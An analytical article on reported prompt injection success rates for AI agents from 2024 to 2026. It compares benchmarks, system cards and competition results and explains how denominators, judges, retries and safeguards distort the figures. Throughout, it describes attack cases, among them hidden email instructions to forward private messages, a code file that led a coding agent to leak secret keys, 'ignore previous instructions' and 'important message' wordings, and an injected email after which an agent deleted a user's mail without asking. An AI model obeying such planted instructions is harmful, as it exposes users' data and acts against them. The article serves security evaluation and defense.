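# Reported prompt injection success rates for AI agents, 2024–2026, and how to judge whether they show real progress

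## What a prompt injection success rate measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser, a code terminal or an email account. While a chatbot answers a question about hotels, an agent can open the booking site, read the page, fill in the form and pay. As it works, the agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and anyone who can place text where the agent will read it can try to give it instructions.

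This attack is called prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction, in type too faint for a person to notice, to forward the user's private messages to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, the attack has succeeded, and the user may see only an ordinary summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a similar example and adds that such attacks scale well because one text planted on a public page can compromise every agent that reads it, and the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are. The danger is greatest when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

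The email trick is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the agent through something it reads. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the instruction into the conversation. Anthropic now uses "prompt injection" on its own to mean only the indirect kind. Older figures sometimes mix the two.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the security company Gray Swan and several universities, attributes a model's tendency to obey instructions in a stranger's email to the way language models take in text. The user's request and the email arrive as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data. Databases had a comparable problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers dealt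 with it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equivalent. Developers have tried putting markers around untrusted text, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them. An agent also can't simply ignore every instruction it finds, because it often needs some of them, such as the description that comes with a new tool.

The paper also describes eleven real attacks. In one, an instruction hidden in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys and leak them through a network command that needed no human approval.

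Prompt injection has no complete fix, so developers measure and publish an attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Most of these rates appear in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports safety tests of a new model. Others come from academic benchmarks and from public competitions that Gray Swan runs. There is no common standard. The news site VentureBeat compared the 2026 disclosures of four large developers and found that no two matched. OpenAI's number was a robustness score, on which higher is better, unlike an attack success rate.

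### Reading a single figure

Testers usually build a set of scenarios and let the attacker try each one several times. Each scenario has a task for the agent, such as summarizing an inbox, and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing messages. The attempt-level rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If every scenario gets the same number of attempts, the scenario-level rate is at least as high as the attempt-level rate, and often several times higher.

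The two can even rank the same systems differently. In one browser test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Sonnet 5, attackers succeeded in 0.93% of attempts when the model used thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before it acts, and in 1.01% when it did not. By scenarios the order flips: 9 of 129 fell with thinking and 7 without. (These are tiny differences, about 12 successful attempts against 13, and nobody should choose a setting on the strength of them.)

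A third possible denominator is the number of attacks the model encountered. Anthropic used it in an earlier browser test because agents take different routes through a website and some never reach the page with the attack.

The numerator of a success rate depends on what counts as a success and who or what judges it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analyzed a large Gray Swan competition, counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user, which is harder to achieve than the action alone. Anthropic used another language model to grade the browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 and warned that the grader might report successes that had not happened. For Opus 5, a program inside the test environment checked whether attacks had succeeded.

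*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge can change a success rate. The paper studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot produce forbidden content, but research on them uses the same statistic as research on prompt injection. One attack translates a harmful request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. Many of the apparent successes were worthless. In 31 of 50 answers, one of the tested models only translated the request back into English.

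The number of tries matters as much as the judge, because a language model's output is partly random and the same input can fail once and work later. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, an old open model, 50 harmful requests in plain wording, with no attack. In the baseline run, neither of those two judges counted any successes. When they drew 100 answers to each request, the stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of that rise may be judge error, since the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a failure for a success.

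A success rate also depends on the type of attacker, which is hard to tell from the percentage. Some tests use a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written in advance and run unchanged against every model. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (the IPI benchmark) uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, selected because they had worked against several models. A fixed set is easy to repeat, but a model that resists known attacks can still fail against new ones. An adaptive attacker changes its attacks after seeing how the tested model responds. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated adaptive attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight.

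Transferred attacks, which are developed against one model and then run against another, fall between these. In the coding test for Opus 5, Anthropic used a version of Shade that had practiced on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios. A low rate in such a test may mean that the new model resists attacks well, but it may also partly reflect that the attacker learned a different model's weaknesses. The opposite bias can arise when a model is tested with attacks that were developed against it. Anthropic treats the IPI result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because the attacks came from a competition in which that model was one of the targets.

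Results also differ by surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking and without added safeguards, against Shade on two surfaces. In coding, no attack succeeded in any scenario, even with 200 attempts each. In computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface directly, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and in 78.6% of scenarios at least one of 200 attempts did. Some of that gap is due to the attacker, because Gray Swan had supplied a stronger version of Shade for the computer-use test. Even so, quoting the coding result as the model's overall prompt injection rate would badly understate its vulnerability in computer use.

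Finally, a success rate may describe the model alone or a product that adds safeguards around the model. Anthropic's prompt injection probes, for example, are detectors that flag content in tool results that looks like an injected instruction. Its auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Such safeguards can greatly lower the rate, and a company that builds its own agent on the bare model may not get them. VentureBeat advised buyers to confirm in writing which of the two rates applies to their setup.

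### One table, three headlines

The browser results for Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, show how much room all this leaves. The test has 129 scenarios, which Anthropic kept out of training and chose so that the agent always sees the attack. Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, supplied the attacks, with ten attempts per scenario and so 1,290 in all. Anthropic classes the test as adaptive, though its description does not specify which model the red-teamers were working against when they developed each attack. With thinking on, the results were these:

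| What Anthropic counted | Safeguards | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | None | about 406 of 1,290 | 31.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | None | 81 of 129 | 62.8% |
| Attempts | Auto mode | 1 of 1,290 | 0.08% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | Auto mode | 1 of 129 | 0.8% |

An editor could accurately write that attackers hijack the agent in almost a third of attempts, that they defeat it in most scenarios, or that fewer than one attack in a thousand gets through. The largest figure in the table is about 800 times the smallest.

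Real coverage has used both ends. VentureBeat built its story on the 31.5%, while explaining that the number looked bad mainly because other developers had published nothing comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relied on the auto-mode column for the next model, where no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, Opus 5 with thinking had fallen to 3.70% of attempts and in 11 scenarios. That is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, but it is hard to square with "solved" for anyone running the model without auto mode. (The Decoder did specify that the near-immunity applied in Anthropic's own software.)

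The rate with safeguards can also change when the rate without them does not. VentureBeat reported that the system card introducing Opus 4.8 in May 2026 gave an attempt-level rate of 0.5% with safeguards. Two months later, with auto mode as the safeguard, the rate was 0.08%. The model's rate without safeguards was 31.5% both times.

Judging whether the model itself has improved requires both rows without safeguards. The auto-mode rows are more relevant to someone deciding whether to give the finished product access to a work account. Neither pair measures the chance that an ordinary browsing session goes wrong, because every test scenario contains an attack that the agent is certain to see, and most web pages contain none. Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually cannot test their attacks on the exact deployment, and that every failed attempt raises their risk of detection.

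### When the attacker can try again

Success within *k* attempts is the probability that an attacker who may try *k* times succeeds at least once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Under this formula, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues note. They add that the formula may not hold when the attacker adapts or when some targets are harder than others, and the second exception matters a great deal.

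When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of success rates within 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the values for the model with thinking:

| Attempts allowed | Reported | Formula with *p* = 4.7% |
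|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula's prediction is slightly too high at ten attempts. At a hundred, it predicts that the attacker will almost certainly succeed, but the attacker failed more than a third of the time.

The 4.7% figure is an average over scenarios that are not equally vulnerable. If each attempt succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never in the other 37%, the average attempt would succeed 4.7% of the time. The attacker would succeed within ten attempts in about 34% of scenarios and within a hundred in 63%, because by then practically every vulnerable scenario would have been breached. These assumed values match all three published rates almost exactly. Many other mixtures would also fit three points, so the match does not prove that the scenarios divide this neatly, but it shows that one average can combine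 scenarios that are eventually breached with others that never are.

The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as *p* grows, so for a given average success rate, variation between scenarios can only lower the overall chance of success. If the tries are independent, applying the formula to the average always gives an upper bound on that chance.

The browser table for Opus 4.8 fits the same pattern. If attacks had succeeded in 31.5% of attempts in each of the 129 scenarios, about 126 scenarios would have had at least one success in ten attempts. Only 81 did, and in those roughly half of all attempts worked. No attempt worked in the other 48. The computer-use test of Opus 5 with thinking and no safeguards is an extreme case. Anthropic reports success in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in one of the 14 scenarios. For a user whose work resembles that scenario, the relevant rate is 7.5%.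 *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, ran each attack three times and likewise found some tasks in which the attack succeeded every time.

An adaptive attacker learns from its failures, which can raise its success rate over repeated attempts above what the formula predicts, but uneven success rates across cases may lower it by more. Anthropic reported that, against Opus 4.5 with thinking in the coding test, Shade succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts and in 10.0% of cases when given 200 attempts, compared with the 45% the formula would give.

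How the success rate changes beyond the last published *k* depends on whether the resistant scenarios are safe or only very hard to break. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from repeated jailbreak attempts on leading models with 159 harmful prompts. The simple formula held for each prompt, but the average over prompts rose far more slowly because a minority of prompts had tiny success probabilities. They proved that if the distribution of per-prompt success probabilities follows a power law near zero, the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for large *k*, where *b* depends on how many very hard prompts there are. Llama 3 8B did not follow this pattern because the attackers could jailbreak it on every prompt within their budget, so there was no group of very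 hard prompts to slow the rise in the average.

The figures for Opus 4.5 up to 100 attempts don't show whether the remaining 37% of scenarios are completely safe or only very hard. If they are completely safe, the attacker's success rate will still be 63% after 1,000 attempts. If they are only very hard, and a power law through the last two published points continues to hold, it will be about 82%. Similarly, an attacker who fails 200 times in a row may still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt, since a rate that high would produce 200 straight failures roughly one time in twenty.

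The 63.0% for Opus 4.5 very probably covers more than indirect prompt injection, although Anthropic does not say so explicitly. The model's system card describes two versions of the Agent Red Teaming result. One covers only indirect injection, and the other adds direct injection and jailbreaks, which raised the rates for every model. In the next model's card, Anthropic reported 16.5% for Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts on indirect attacks alone, after Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors. The regrading may account for part of the difference. The arithmetic above works the same way for either set, but 63.0% is a poor starting point for estimating how often a poisoned email or web page hijacks the agent.

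Press coverage mostly failed to make this distinction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave all three values simply as prompt injection rates. A VentureBeat comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's testing methods presented them as coding results, but the system card's coding results are much lower, at 0.3% and 10.0%.

To judge how much of the fall in published rates between 2024 and late 2026 is real progress, we need to know how often attacks succeeded against the first agents, up to mid-2025, and how far Anthropic's rates have dropped since then for models without added safeguards. We also need to know what OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have published, and whether independent competitions and government tests show the same decline. Some of the decline comes from safeguards around the model, and some may come from changes in the tests between releases,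 so we have to assess each separately. We also have to check whether low rates hold up when a stronger attacker repeats the test, and whether different developers' rates can be compared at all.

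## Rates reported for the first agents, 2024 to mid-2025

Tests of the first agents reported prompt injection success rates from about 1% to 92%. Developers have since replaced every model in this section, so these rates don't describe any current agent. They matter only as a baseline for later claims that rates have fallen.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office suite with email, calendar and files, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code from the inbox to an outside address. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers avoided using a language model as judge because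 an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

For the main comparison they used one fixed attack, a note that claims to be an important message from the user and asks the agent to do another job first. Each case got one attempt, so the attempt-level and scenario-level rates are the same number. The agents had no safeguards beyond whatever their developers had built in. These are the results for eight of the ten models:

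| Model | User tasks solved, no attack | User tasks solved under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
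| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, but it was also the least useful agent, solving only a quarter of the user's tasks with no attacker present. An agent that often fails at the user's tasks will also often fail at the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested this as the reason more capable models tended to be easier to attack. It can't fully explain the differences between models, because Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o, yet the attack succeeded against it about a quarter as often.

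The averages combine very different success rates. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, perhaps because the attacker controls much of the text that the agent's tools return. One travel goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details, and it never succeeded. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, which counted as a failed attack.

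The wording of the attack also strongly affected its success rate. Against GPT-4o, a bare to-do note worked 3.7% of the time, a demand to ignore previous instructions 5.4%, and the "important message" 57.7%. Addressing GPT-4o as Claude roughly halved the success rate of that message. The 57.7% does not match the 47.7% in the table above, although both are for the same type of attack on the same model. The paper's introduction also gives a rate of under 25% for the best agents, which fits neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same paper therefore contains 2024 success rates of 4%, 48% and 58% for GPT-4o.

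The researchers also tested defenses on GPT-4o. The most effective made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside content. An agent that has picked only the email-reading tool can't send anything, even if an email contains instructions to do so. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but it can't help when the user's own task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases. A separate detector brought the rate down to about 8% but interfered much more with the user's tasks. It raised many false alarms, and the agent stopped at each one, so under attack the agent finished only 21% of the user's tasks, compared with 50% without the detector.

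AgentDojo has changed since 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute fixed bugs in the tasks in *AgentDojo-Inspect*, its modified copy of the benchmark, and most of the fixes have since been added to the original. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo as having over 900 combinations of user task and attack, up from 629. A 2026 score is comparable with those in the table above only if both come from the same version.

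### The January 2025 retest

In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known AgentDojo attacks much better than the June version. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested whether new attacks would succeed more often. It reported the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025.

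CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model, using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment. They then ran the attacks on office tasks they had held back, so they could not have raised the success rate just by tailoring the text to those tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

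The model was the same in both measurements, so the entire 70-point gap comes from the attacker. Anthropic's training may explain why the first number was so low. Willison (2024) quotes the company as saying that it built internal sets of prompt injection attacks and trained the new model on them. However, the quoted passage defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user (direct injection), so it is unclear how much of the training involved poisoned emails or web pages.

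CAISI also tested repeated attempts, using five attack goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and the average rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each attack. As with Opus 4.5, the rate after repeated attempts was well below what the simple formula predicts, which suggests that some cases were much harder than others.

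The five goals also differ greatly in how much harm they would do. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which could give them control of the user's computer. They succeeded much less often at stealing files, but CAISI warned against dismissing this attack because a single success would do so much harm. An average that gives these attacks the same weight as sending a harmless email is a poor measure of risk.

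CAISI's retest covered one model. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming competition, held later in 2025, opened many more models to public attack.

### Agents that were hijacked but failed

The results for AgentDojo's weakest models suggested that some agents may be safe only because they lack the skill to carry out an attack. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested this for browser agents by scoring every attack twice. A language model judged whether the agent had started to pursue the attacker's goal, and a fixed rule checked whether the agent had achieved that goal.

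The agents worked on private copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user could, such as posting a comment or opening an issue (a report of a problem in a project). The attacker had 21 goals, including deleting a project and changing the email address on an account. Combining each goal with two simple user tasks and two handwritten attack templates made 84 cases per agent.

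OpenAI's o1, in the more vulnerable of two setups, started to follow the attacker's instructions in 72 of the 84 cases but completed the attack in only 14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking started in 45 and completed 3. One version of GPT-4o started in 36 and completed 3, and adding a warning about hijacking to its instructions reduced those counts to 19 and 1.

In one run, the user asked the agent to comment on an issue, and a planted message directed it to the account settings to make the user's profile public. The agent opened the settings page, lost track of the planted instruction, and went looking for the issue again. By then it had also lost track of which issue the user meant, so it completed neither task.

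Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence." Even with no attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, operating a desktop through screenshots, solved only 2% of a set of ordinary tasks on the same two sites. An agent that was just as easy to fool but better at using websites would complete more of the attacker's goals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3 completed attacks out of 84 are therefore a misleadingly low baseline, and the 45 cases in which it began to obey the attacker are a better indication of how well it resisted.

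Later papers give reasons why even the higher number may be too low. *WASP* asked some agents to comment that "we are working on it," but *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue description that contains the attack. That paper substitutes a task in which the right comment depends on the description. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adds that an agent may appear to resist because following the injection takes too much work. Its version of the test includes an easier attacker goal, in which the agent only has to click a link.

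### The first figures from developers

OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing rates for their own agents in early 2025. The rates below all come from test cases that the companies prepared themselves. For Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, Anthropic reported the share of attacks prevented, so the success rates given here are 100% minus that share.

| Agent | Cases | Surface | Rate before the protections tested | Rate after |
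|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios | Browser | 62% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 176 tasks | Computer use | 26% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 600 scenarios | Computer use | 29% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | About 600 scenarios | Computer use | 31% | 14% |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Browser | 23.6% | 11.2% |

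OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports prompt injection success rates for Operator, an agent that used a browser by looking at screenshots. OpenAI built the test from situations in which earlier versions of the model had at some point fallen for an attack, so the starting rate of 62% was high by design. Instructions to the model alone lowered the rate to 47%, and the final model reached 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning.

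In May 2025, OpenAI repeated the test on a version of Operator based on its o3 model, and the rate fell from 23% to 20%. The test has 31 scenarios, so a drop of three percentage points amounts to about one scenario.

None of these percentages includes Operator's main safeguard, a monitor that pauses the agent when it detects a possible injection on the screen. OpenAI tested the monitor separately on 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions. It caught 76 of them and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, so the 99% may partly reflect attacks the company had just tuned the monitor to catch.

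Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says the model was trained to resist prompt injections and protected by classifiers that halt it when they detect one. It reports that 88% of attacks were prevented with these protections and 74% with "no mitigations," which means success rates of 12% and 26%. It is unclear whether "no mitigations" also excludes the training. If it does, the 26% rate belongs to a less well-trained model than the one Anthropic released. The classifiers seem to have interrupted little legitimate work, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

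Three months later, Claude 4 did no better without safeguards. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 prevented 71% of attacks and Sonnet 4 prevented 69%, compared with 74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison noticed the drop and added that letting one attack in ten through, even with safeguards, was "still really bad." The three-point gap between Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is small enough to be chance. The models may also have been tested on different sets. Anthropic had expanded the test from 176 tasks to around 600 scenarios but listed exactly the same two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as before, so either that model happened to score the same on the larger set or Anthropic reused its old results.

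Anthropic published the last of these early figures when it offered a browser extension to 1,000 subscribers. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of the 123 cases before the company added new safeguards and in 11.2% afterwards. In one successful attack, an email supposedly from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene," and Claude deleted them without asking the user first.

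The text of the announcement gives 23.6% as the rate without safety mitigations, but its chart caption says the product had "only previous safety mitigations," so the rate for the model alone could have been higher. The 23.6% is also a rate per case, and it doesn't show in what share of scenarios an attack succeeded. About 29 cases succeeded, and with roughly four cases per scenario, they could have come from as few as six or seven scenarios or from all 29 scenarios.

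Anthropic ran these tests in autonomous mode, in which Claude acts without asking for most approvals, so we can infer little from them about users who confirmed each risky step. Willison (2025) called the 11.2% measured in this mode "a catastrophic failure rate." The new safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people. Anthropic had developed the safeguards with such attacks in mind, so the zero is weak evidence about attacks it had not thought of.

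### Choosing a starting point

The results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much a comparison depends on the baseline. Suppose attackers work on a later model for a while and reach a success rate of 30%. That is almost three times the 11% rate, but nearly two-thirds lower than the 81% rate. The comparison with 81% is fairer, because in both cases the attackers could adapt to the model.

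The same mistake can also exaggerate progress. If AgentDojo's old attack succeeded against the later model only 1% of the time, comparing that with 81% would suggest an enormous improvement, but most of the drop would come from returning to a weaker attack. The 1% should instead be compared with 11%, and that difference would show only that the model had become better at resisting an attack that had been public since 2024.

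Apparent progress for browser agents also depends on which figures are compared. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for its Chrome extension with Opus 4.8 in internal tests. That is almost 300 times lower than the 23.6% reported in August 2025, or 140 times lower than the 11.2%. The 11.2% is the better comparison because, like the 0.08% figure, it includes the newest safeguards of its time. But without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in the professional red-teamers' browser test, so someone comparing that figure with the 23.6% could just as easily report that the model had become worse.

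Neither conclusion about the model would be sound, because the tests used different attacks and the 23.6% already included some safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic published another browser test, with an adaptive attacker, in which 13.8% of the attacks that Sonnet 4 encountered succeeded against the model on its own. That test also included newer models, so it is a better starting point for judging whether the models themselves improved.

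## Anthropic's rates for models without added safeguards, late 2025 to late 2026

Anthropic has published the longest series of prompt injection rates for models running without added safeguards, but the series has breaks because the company replaced or altered its tests several times. Two models' rates are comparable only if both models faced the same test, and the safest sign of that is a single document that reports the rates side by side. The table below includes only such comparisons. Rates can be compared only within a row.

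Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model, followed by Sonnet and Opus, and Mythos is the most capable. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stricter safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are unrelated to prompt injection, but they complicate the measurements because when a misuse classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. This handover, called fallback, was active in the September 2026 tests.

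The November 2025 row comes from a post by Anthropic. The spring 2026 row comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The July rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, and the September rows come from its system card for Fable 5.1. All the 2026 rates are for models with thinking.

| Test | What the rate counts | Rates, oldest model first |
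|---|---|---|
| Browser, automated attacker, November 2025 | Attacks the model encountered | Sonnet 4: 13.8%; Sonnet 4.5: 13.8%; Haiku 4.5: 12.0%; Opus 4.5: 8.0% |
| Computer use, spring 2026 | Single attempts | Opus 4.6: 17.8%; Sonnet 4.6: 12.0%; Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
| Coding, July 2026 | All attempts | Opus 4.8: 7.03%; Mythos 5: 0.45%; Sonnet 5: 0.31%; Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Computer use, July 2026 | All attempts | Opus 4.8: 7.14%; Mythos 5: 0.82%; Sonnet 5: 2.25%; Opus 5: 0.54% |
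| Browser, professional red-teamers, July 2026 | All attempts | Opus 4.8: 31.5%; Mythos 5: 29.7%; Sonnet 5: 0.93%; Opus 5: 3.70% |
| IPI benchmark, July 2026 | Success within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Sonnet 5: 5.9%; Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Computer use, September 2026, with fallback | All attempts | Fable 5: 2.50%; Fable 5.1: 0.07% |
| Browser, September 2026, with fallback | All attempts | Fable 5: 6.04%; Fable 5.1: 2.64% |
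| IPI benchmark, September 2026, with fallback | Success within 15 attempts | Fable 5: 6.5%; Fable 5.1: 1.0% |

Between Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and Opus 5, released in July, the rate fell about 13-fold in both coding and computer use and 8.5-fold in the browser. Those are big improvements for two months, but on the IPI benchmark the two models differ by less than a factor of three.

No row contains both a 2025 model and a 2026 model, so the table can't show how far the rate fell over the whole year. Multiplying the falls from different rows wouldn't show this either, because the size of a fall depends on the test. All four July rows include Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the ratio between their rates ranges from 2.8 to 13.

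### Two browser tests that don't connect

In November 2025 Anthropic tested four models in its Chrome extension against an automated attacker, which made 100 attempts in each environment, trying and combining many techniques known to work. Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) had the same attack success rate. Haiku 4.5 had a slightly lower rate, despite being a smaller model. The rate for Opus 4.5 was about two-fifths lower than for the Sonnet models.

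Each of those rates is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, but the attempts aren't independent, because an attack that works once in an environment will probably work there again. At 100 attempts per environment, 3,200 attempts would cover only 32 environments. If two of those went from always breached to never breached, that would be enough to produce the 5.8-point gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

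Anthropic's training gives at least one reason to expect improvement. The company plants prompt injections in simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning to reward its models for recognizing them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions sound official or urgent.

The July 2026 browser test, which had 129 scenarios and ten attempts in each, produced a rate of 31.5% for Opus 4.8. That is almost four times the 8.0% for Opus 4.5 six months earlier, but the test had changed in several ways. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic says that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative ones. Anthropic also picked the environments so that the model always saw the attack, and it ran the models in Claude Cowork instead of the Chrome extension.

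Any of these changes could affect the rate, and no model appears in both tests, so we can't tell by how much. Opus 4.8's 31.5% would be an improvement if Opus 4.5 had scored 50% in the newer environments, but a serious step backwards if it had scored 5%.

A third browser figure, for Mythos Preview, doesn't fit with the others. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that attackers succeeded against the model without safeguards in 1 of 148 cases (0.7%). A few months later, they succeeded against its successor, Mythos 5, in 71 of the 129 July scenarios (55%). A much harder browser test is a more likely explanation than a more vulnerable model, because when Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's vulnerability to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

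In the July test, the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is hard to attribute to chance. The number of breached scenarios fell from 81 to 11. In the remaining 11, attacks still succeeded more than 40% of the time, compared with about half the time in Opus 4.8's 81. So Opus 5 improved mainly by withstanding every attempt in about 70 more scenarios, with little reduction in the attack success rate in scenarios that were still breached.

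In September, Anthropic explained that its browser attacks were first generated against Opus 4.7 and then run against newer models. That description covers a later version of the test, with 110 environments, but the July attacks may well have the same origin. If so, Opus 4.8 faced attacks that red-teamers had fitted to its immediate predecessor, and some of its high rate could be due to the two models' similarity. This can't fully explain the rate, because Mythos 5 belongs to a different line of models and was nearly as vulnerable.

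The July and September browser rows don't form a continuous series either. The rate was 29.7% for Mythos 5 in July and 6.04% for Fable 5 in September, even though they are the same underlying model.

### Coding, and a rate that rose from zero

The coding rates for successive Opus models fell, rose and fell again. Shade succeeded in 0.3% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It failed every time against Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat reported. The rate was 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for Opus 5. Taken at face value, these results mean that Opus 4.8, which Shade could hijack in 23 of 40 scenarios, was easier to hijack than Opus 4.6, released less than four months earlier.

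A change in the attacker could produce the same pattern. Gray Swan trains the attacker, Shade, on earlier Claude models for this test. In February, those could only be models older than Opus 4.6. If Gray Swan retrained Shade before July, it could have used Opus 4.6 or 4.7, the models closest to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July card doesn't name the models used to train Shade or compare the attacker with February's. The rise from 0% to 7.03% may therefore reflect a weaker model, a stronger attacker or both, so the table omits it.

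Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be validly compared because both faced the same trained attacker in July. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 per model. About 560 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 45 against Opus 5.

The number of breached scenarios fell much less, from 23 to 13, which is the reverse of the browser result. In a scenario that Shade could breach, it succeeded on average about 24 times in 200 against Opus 4.8 and three or four times against Opus 5. An attacker with 200 tries still got through to Opus 5 in a third of the scenarios. The twelvefold drop in successful attempts is more relevant to a developer whose agent would face a single poisoned file, while the drop from 23 to 13 is more relevant if an attacker can plant hundreds of variants.

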